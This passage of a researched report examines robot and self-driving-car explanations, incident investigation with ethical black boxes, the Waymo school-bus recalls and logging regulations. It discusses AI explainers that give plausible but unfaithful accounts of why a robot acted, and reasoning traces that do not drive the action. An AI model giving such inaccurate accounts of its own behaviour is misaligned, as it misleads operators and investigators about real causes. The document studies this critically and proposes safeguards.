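In the most direct test of false explanations, Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that drove correctly every time. Each scene came in three versions with different explanations. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, its explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist. Participants then rated the car.

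| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People penalize false explanations when they notice them. Participants even rated the car's driving as worse, although it was identical in all three versions. This can be a sensible response, although Kaufman and colleagues found it surprising. Labeling a pedestrian as a cyclist is evidence that the car misperceives the road if the system that drives it also produces the explanations, but the same error is no evidence about the driving if a separate commentator produces them. Participants therefore needed to know the source of the explanations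 to judge the car properly.

These errors were also easy to spot, because the pedestrian was in plain view and each person watched the same scene with different explanations. The doorway story has no such visible contradiction. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues are particularly concerned about misleading explanations when users find it hard to judge whether a system is correct. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

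Researchers have tested empty or deliberately unfaithful explanations in other automated aids, with conflicting results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested an app that recommends food. They gave 30 people real explanations, no explanations or "placebic" ones, which have the form of a justification but contain no information. They found that placebic explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones, but the study was small and measured reported trust, not reliance.

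In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but have low faithfulness. Participants decided whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't automatically increase reliance, at least when people have their own opinions about the answer. An operator who asks why a robot stopped may not have such an opinion.

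Explanations can also affect trust much less than performance does. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model that explained its plans and one that didn't. Trust depended more on whether the plans were correct. But people can check a plan against the rules of a task, whereas they often can't observe what an explanation of a robot's behavior describes.

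As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how operators rely on a robot after a true report of its behavior and after an equally plausible but false reconstruction. Kaufman and colleagues used explanations that people could see were false, and the delivery study used invented causes without a true version for comparison. Operators probably couldn't tell the two apart if both fitted everything they could observe, but it is harder to predict what they would do as a result.

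### How explanations help people step in

Supporters of robot explanations can argue that an imperfect explanation is better for an operator than none. The user studies by Das and colleagues and with RONAR are good evidence that explanations can help people identify faults.

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam et al., 2024) describes a robot that fetched screws for a coworker. The robot continuously checked its assumptions about itself and its surroundings, and when one was violated, it explained the problem before the task failed. In a study with 186 people, participants found this robot more intelligent and trustworthy than one that explained failures only afterwards, and they found its explanations easier to understand. They only watched videos, so the study didn't test whether they would have given the robot better help.

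In these examples, however, the explanations were useful because they contained correct information about the fault. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot reported the result of a check its own program had run. The evidence doesn't extend to an explainer that guesses. Robb and colleagues' results also show that leaving out the circumstances can remove the benefit.

Imperfect explanations can also help by exposing a robot's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* with 39 people in a driving simulator. The car's explanations were either vague enough to hide its perception errors or specific enough to reveal them. With specific explanations, people felt less safe and more anxious when there were many errors than when there were few. In an earlier study, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), revealing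 errors had no significant effect on passengers if the errors had no consequences.

The extra anxiety may be a drawback for a passenger but could be useful for a remote operator. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that knowing about such flaws could help operators recognize when to take control. But this works only if the explanation contains what the car's own system detected. If the car mistakes a van for a bus, a separate model given the same video might correctly identify the van, and its description would hide the car's error from the operator.

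The vague message in the puzzle study may be the best evidence that imperfect explanations are still useful. When the robot ignored its mistakes, some participants were unsure whether to help, and one wondered whether they had misread the puzzle. Saying "Something might have gone wrong" was enough to prompt participants to look. To say this, the robot must detect a problem but doesn't need to know its cause. Since the message led to about as much trust as an exact diagnosis, designers have little reason to let a robot invent a diagnosis.

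### Displays that might calibrate trust

The best evidence is for telling operators how uncertain a system is, though it comes from driving, not from robots that explain themselves in words. Omeiza and colleagues describe two studies by Kunze and colleagues. In one, an animated heartbeat showed how uncertain the automation was, which helped operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. In the other, a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and helped people take over control more effectively.

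These displays can work only if the signal rises when the automation is more likely to fail. A language model that adds "probably" to its sentences doesn't necessarily provide such a signal. Users may also resist expressions of doubt, as the blind participants in the guide-robot study liked their absence. But leaving doubt out would deprive users of a warning they might need.

The specific explanations in Omeiza and colleagues' study partly succeeded in calibrating trust, since passengers felt less safe as the explanations revealed more errors. But passengers couldn't take control, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have improved their decisions. Edmonds and colleagues' display of the robot's planned steps increased trust and helped people predict the robot, but nobody tested whether trust would have fallen for a less capable robot.

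Source labels and links to the record are still only proposals, and none of the experiments above tested them. A source label would state what the explainer had access to, for example "written from video, without data from the policy." Sarkar similarly suggests that a system should state that it can't explain its own behavior. A link would take the operator from each claim to the log entry or video frame it is based on. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) also warn that language models can give misleading yet convincing explanations. They propose combining words with gestures and graphics and adapting the level of detail to the user, but their position paper reports no experiment.

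Both ideas have foreseeable weaknesses. Operators may stop reading a label that appears on every message. A link from "I stopped to let the person through" would open a frame showing a person, which could make the false explanation more convincing. A link to the obstacle's logged position would be more useful.

Researchers could test a label by showing operators some stops caused by people and some caused by reflections, all explained with the same sentence. Half the operators would see the label, and the researchers would count how often each group asked for a check of the robot. If the label led to more checks after both kinds of stop, it would only have made operators more suspicious. If the additional checks came mainly after stops caused by reflections, the label would have improved calibration, but operators would probably need other information, such as the logged position, to tell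 the stops apart.

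## Robot explanations as evidence in incident review

After an injury, a robot's wrong explanation can influence which part engineers repair and whom people blame, though the same error may matter little to an operator after a harmless stop. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for investigating accidents with robots that work among people, based on practice in aviation and other safety-critical industries. Investigators in those fields ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

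A language model is most useful in incident review for finding out what happened, but it can usually only propose causes. It can search a long recording for the moment when something fell, and anyone can check its answer against the video. Its advice on prevention depends on the causes it proposes, so a mistaken cause can lead to the wrong repair.

The framework includes an invented case that illustrates these limits. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her home robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's log shows faulty camera data, an unreliable connection to the home's central hub and no record of the fall. The cleaner tells investigators in an interview that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors. An explainer working from the log could have reported the connection problem but not the use of disinfectant, which the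 log did not record.

The investigators use *why-because analysis*, which links events in a diagram and tests each link by asking whether the outcome would still have occurred without the supposed cause. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because it also relied on the hub. "She wasn't wearing her bracelet" would therefore be a true and plausible explanation for the missing alarm, but it fails this test. Repairing only the robot's sensors would not have helped either, because the robot still couldn't have sent an alarm.

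### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an *ethical black box*, because they consider it irresponsible to use robots among people without one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard with three kinds of record:

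- One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- Another gives the number of stored data records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining records describe the robot's operation. They can include motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera images, spoken or typed commands, the robot's replies and its decisions.

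A decision consists of a four-digit code and an optional reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the reason is "obstacle detected". The same record contains readings from eight infrared sensors, two of which differ from the rest, so an investigator can compare the stated reason with them.

The black box stores the robot's replies to people in a separate field. If the delivery robot in the hypothetical glass door example tells a supervisor, "I stopped to let the person through," the black box records that sentence as a reply, with the time it was given. The decision to stop has its own earlier entry, so an investigator can distinguish what the control software produced during the event from the explanation the robot gave later.

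This separation works best if engineers wrote the control rules by hand, because the code can then record which rule applied. A VLA has no such rule to record. Its developers might store its reasoning trace as the "reason", but Song and colleagues showed that a trace need not drive the action. The decision field would then also contain a narrative, although one produced earlier. Even a genuine entry of "obstacle detected" at the glass door would not show whether the obstacle was a person or a reflection.

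In Winfield and colleagues' design, data flow only from the robot to the black box, so recording cannot affect the robot's behavior. They also want the black box to help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that a robot reading its own black box would break this one-way flow. A separate explainer working from a copy of the data would avoid the problem.

The draft lets the manufacturer omit almost all the operational fields, as well as the robot's version number. The suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten, so the camera images could easily miss a brief reflection. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

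### The mock exoskeleton accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a black box in a staged accident in February 2024. Volunteers played warehouse staff, including Paul, who wore a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes. In the story, Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working alone, and a box falls on his face and knocks him out.

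Two volunteer investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log. The black box was designed to store 12 values every second, covering the wearer's muscle signals, the resulting motor decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault that day, it recorded no data from the muscle sensors.

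Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at that time, which supports Paul. But without the muscle data the investigators couldn't be confident, so they left open whether Mike had been pushed or had tripped.

The investigators reached a firmer conclusion about the box. Paul said the exoskeleton had suddenly stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. The senior manager thought Paul was upset after the scuffle and might have made a wrong movement. But every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. This was correct, because the organizers had planned the power cut.

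The manager's account was a plausible reconstruction, since Paul was upset and upset people make mistakes. A language model given the witness statements without the log might well have offered the same explanation.

Winfield and colleagues describe the log as unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal because a row of zeros could mean that the black box had failed. Paul testified that the exoskeleton stopped moving, which a fault in the black box alone would not have caused. His account and the log together made a strong case for a power loss, although each was open to doubt.

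One recommendation was a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load if it loses power. This would help no matter what had cut the power, so investigators can sometimes prevent a repeat without finding the original cause. The exercise involved only two investigators, though, and its lead, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework. It also didn't include a language model.

### Testimony, expert opinion or hypothesis

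A safety review has to decide how much weight to give a robot's account of an incident. One option is to treat it as testimony. A human witness was present and may know something that no instrument recorded, but the 2020 framework treats testimony as potentially unreliable and recommends forensic evidence to support any causal conclusion drawn from it. A robot's account can offer comparable inside knowledge only if it reports the process that produced the robot's behavior, which a separate model that reads the video afterwards can't do.

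Such a model does work closer to an expert's. The exoskeleton investigators found the log hard to interpret and wished they had a specialist on the team. But an expert can explain a method and point to results on similar cases. Published tests of failure explainers don't provide that kind of support for explanations that place the cause inside a learned policy.

It is therefore safer to treat a generated explanation as a hypothesis, which can suggest what to test but is not itself evidence. This holds even for explainers that do report causes, such as software that reruns a behavior tree with altered values. Investigators can repeat the rerun themselves and use its result as evidence, to which the written explanation adds nothing.

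Agreement among explainers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If five language models are given the same video and all name the person at the door, they may all be relying on the same assumption. Their answers don't corroborate one another the way Paul's testimony and the log did.

### Ordinary stops and incidents

The limit on explanations written from a record matters more after an incident, because incidents are not a random sample of a robot's behavior. In the doorway example, people caused 90% of ordinary stops and reflections caused 10%, and the records looked the same in both cases. If people cause only 40% of the stops that end in an incident, an explainer that always names a person as the cause will be right about 90% of ordinary stops but only 40% of those in incident reviews.

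Such a shift could easily occur. A person walks on after a few seconds, and the robot drives away. A reflection may last for an hour and leave the robot standing in the doorway until someone trips over it. Of 1,000 stops, 900 would be for people and 100 for reflections. If someone trips after 4 of the 900 and 6 of the 100, people account for 40% of the incidents. A stop for a reflection is then 13.5 times as likely to end in an incident:

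$$\frac{6/100}{4/900}=13.5.$$

The explainer's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because only ten of the 1,000 stops ended in an incident. An explainer given these figures could name the reflection after every incident but would be right only 60% of the time.

Better logging would help more. As before, suppose the logged position of the obstacle lies on the glass in eight out of ten reflection cases and in none of the stops for people. If the same is true of incidents, the best explanations would be right in

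$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 = 88\%$$

of cases. In practice, nobody may know what share of incidents each cause accounts for. If earlier reviews accepted the explainer's answers, their files would show that people had caused every incident, and an explainer trained on those files would learn the same mistake.

### The first explanation an investigator hears

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or story they hear. After the exoskeleton exercise, the two investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they might have asked more specific questions. But they also saw a danger in starting with the log, because it can be persuasive even though it is incomplete. Their impressions are not a measurement of anchoring.

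A generated explanation probably poses a greater risk of misleading investigators than a raw log does, because it already gives a cause. An investigator who reads "I stopped to let the person through" may look for a person in the video, find one, and then ask witnesses where that person was going. Each answer seems to support the explanation, so the investigator may never check whether the robot stopped because of light on the glass.

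Generated summaries can help investigators find the right part of a long recording, as they did for RONAR's users, so withholding all generated text would remove a useful aid. Investigators could instead start by asking only for a timeline, and ask about causes only after writing down their own ideas.

If the engineers accept the wrong cause, they may spend weeks improving how the robot detects people, and it will still stop for reflections. An incorrect finding can also be worse than leaving the question open because people stop looking for the real cause. The finding may even shift blame to the passerby.

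### Waymo and the school buses

A series of robotaxi incidents in fall 2025 shows how different causes can lead to the same behavior. Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Media reports prompted the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation on October 17, according to its file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

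Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be in the way. In those cases, Waymo wrote, the software "reasoned that it should proceed".

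That phrase could have come from a robot's own account, but the finding came from Waymo's engineers, who had noticed a rise in such events and analyzed them in October. The notice also relies on timing, since the behavior appeared only with the new release even though the features had been there earlier. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than a test that changes only the prediction method, because a release can contain other changes. The notice includes no logs or replay results for an outsider to check, and doesn't mention any generated explanation. Its field for the cause is blank, although the defect description gives one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about earlier collisions with gates and chains, the same field contains only "NR".

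Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. On January 12, 2026, another of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and then drove past it while children were boarding. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove on after the worker answered "No".

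Someone with only the video could have given the September explanation for the January incident, and it would have sounded just as convincing. The remote worker's message suggests a different problem, which a change in the software's priorities might not fix. But the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. To test the explanation based on that message, investigators would have to find out whether the car would have stayed put if the worker had answered "Yes", and why the worker answered "No".

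NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles on November 9, 2026, because most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025. It still has to determine what caused them. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but incidents can occur without citations.

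Later that month, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fault was again that a car could move off when it should have waited, but this similarity is not evidence of a shared cause. A company can also reduce a risk before it has a repair. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for an earlier 2026 recall over closed freeway construction zones.

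### A review in four steps

Investigators could combine a black box, why-because analysis and the cited-cause test in a procedure like the following. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal on real incidents.

1. Preserve the raw record and the exact version of the software before asking for any account. A robot that stays switched on can overwrite its log, and an update can replace the policy. The saved copy should include the camera images, the policy's weights and settings, messages to and from remote staff, and the explainer's version and prompt.
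2. Obtain the account and label each statement as *observed* (visible in video or seen by a witness), *logged* (recorded by the robot's software) or *inferred*.
3. List rival causes, starting with those the investigators wrote down before they read the account. Note what evidence would distinguish them.
4. Replay the run with the cited cause removed and everything else unchanged. Then do the same for each rival cause, and for combinations of them.

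For the glass door, the labels might look like this:

| Statement | Label | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A person was walking past." | Observed | Whether the policy responded to the person |
| "I detected an obstacle." | Logged | What the obstacle was |
| "The obstacle was the person." | Inferred | Whether it was the reflection |
| "I stopped to let the person through." | Inferred | Whether the robot would have stopped anyway |

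The first two statements are true and easy to confirm, which can make the other two seem better supported than they are. The labels show that the evidence does not cover the part of the account that gives a cause.

For the replay, engineers feed the stored images to the saved policy. They should first use the unedited images, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the stop can't explain it. They then edit out the person alone, the reflection alone, and both together. As a control, they should also edit out something irrelevant, such as a potted plant, to check whether the editing itself changes the policy's response.

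Investigators can use stored images alone to test the robot's decision to stop. To find out what would have happened if it had driven on, they need a simulator or the real doorway, because the robot would have received different images.

### Random policies and lost scenes

Some policies choose actions partly at random, so the same images can lead to different actions. The first three steps still work, but a single replay is weak evidence. If the engineers saved the random numbers that the policy used, they can reproduce the run exactly. Otherwise, they have to replay it many times and compare how often the robot stops.

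Suppose the robot stops in 80 of 100 replays with the original images, 78 with the person removed, and 5 with the reflection removed. The reflection matters much more than the person. If these rates are accurate, at most 5 of the 80 stops would have happened without the reflection, so there is at least a 94% chance (75 out of 80) that the stop which led to the injury depended on it. The investigators can report that probability, but they can't be certain about that stop.

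Engineers can't replay the incident if nobody saved the camera images and the scene can't be rebuilt, perhaps because the sun has moved or the building's managers have replaced the door. They can still test the policy at similar doors, which may show that reflections often make it stop. That would make the reflection a more likely cause, but it wouldn't prove that the reflection caused this stop. The investigators should then leave both possible causes in their findings and state their confidence in each, as the exoskeleton team did for the scuffle.

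If the saved policy is missing too, even tests at similar doors may mislead, because a newer version may respond differently. Labeling and listing causes are still possible, but they can only show what the investigators don't know. Engineers also can't rerun the remote worker's judgment under the same conditions, though they can feed the car a different answer from the worker.

### Logging and reporting rules

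The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction supports the first step of the procedure above.

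Most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements to these dates. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

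The amendment also changed the rules for machinery, a category that includes many robots. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and its 2023 text already requires machines whose behavior changes through learning to be able to record data on their safety software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

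The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, provides for inspectors to investigate incidents with self-driving vehicles in order to reduce risks, not to assign blame. It also allows the government to require companies to collect and share information. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government's target for full operation was the second half of 2027. In Great Britain, accident-reporting regulations in force since October 2013 require employers to report deaths and certain injuries at work, whether or not a robot was involved.

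In the US, a NHTSA order first issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The version in force since June 16, 2025, sets a five-day deadline for the more serious ones. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, the company notified NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to the agency. Separate federal rules specify what a car's event data recorder must store, if the car has one. The required data include speed and braking, but not why the driving software chose an action. Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours and a work-related hospital admission within 24.

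None of these rules appears to set a standard for explanations that a language model writes about an incident. The closest is the AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect a person, such as those about a job or a loan. That right requires the organization using the system to explain the system's role in the decision, not the cause of an accident. NHTSA's crash reports include a written narrative, but the agency's order doesn't appear to require a company to disclose whether a language model wrote it or what data the model received.
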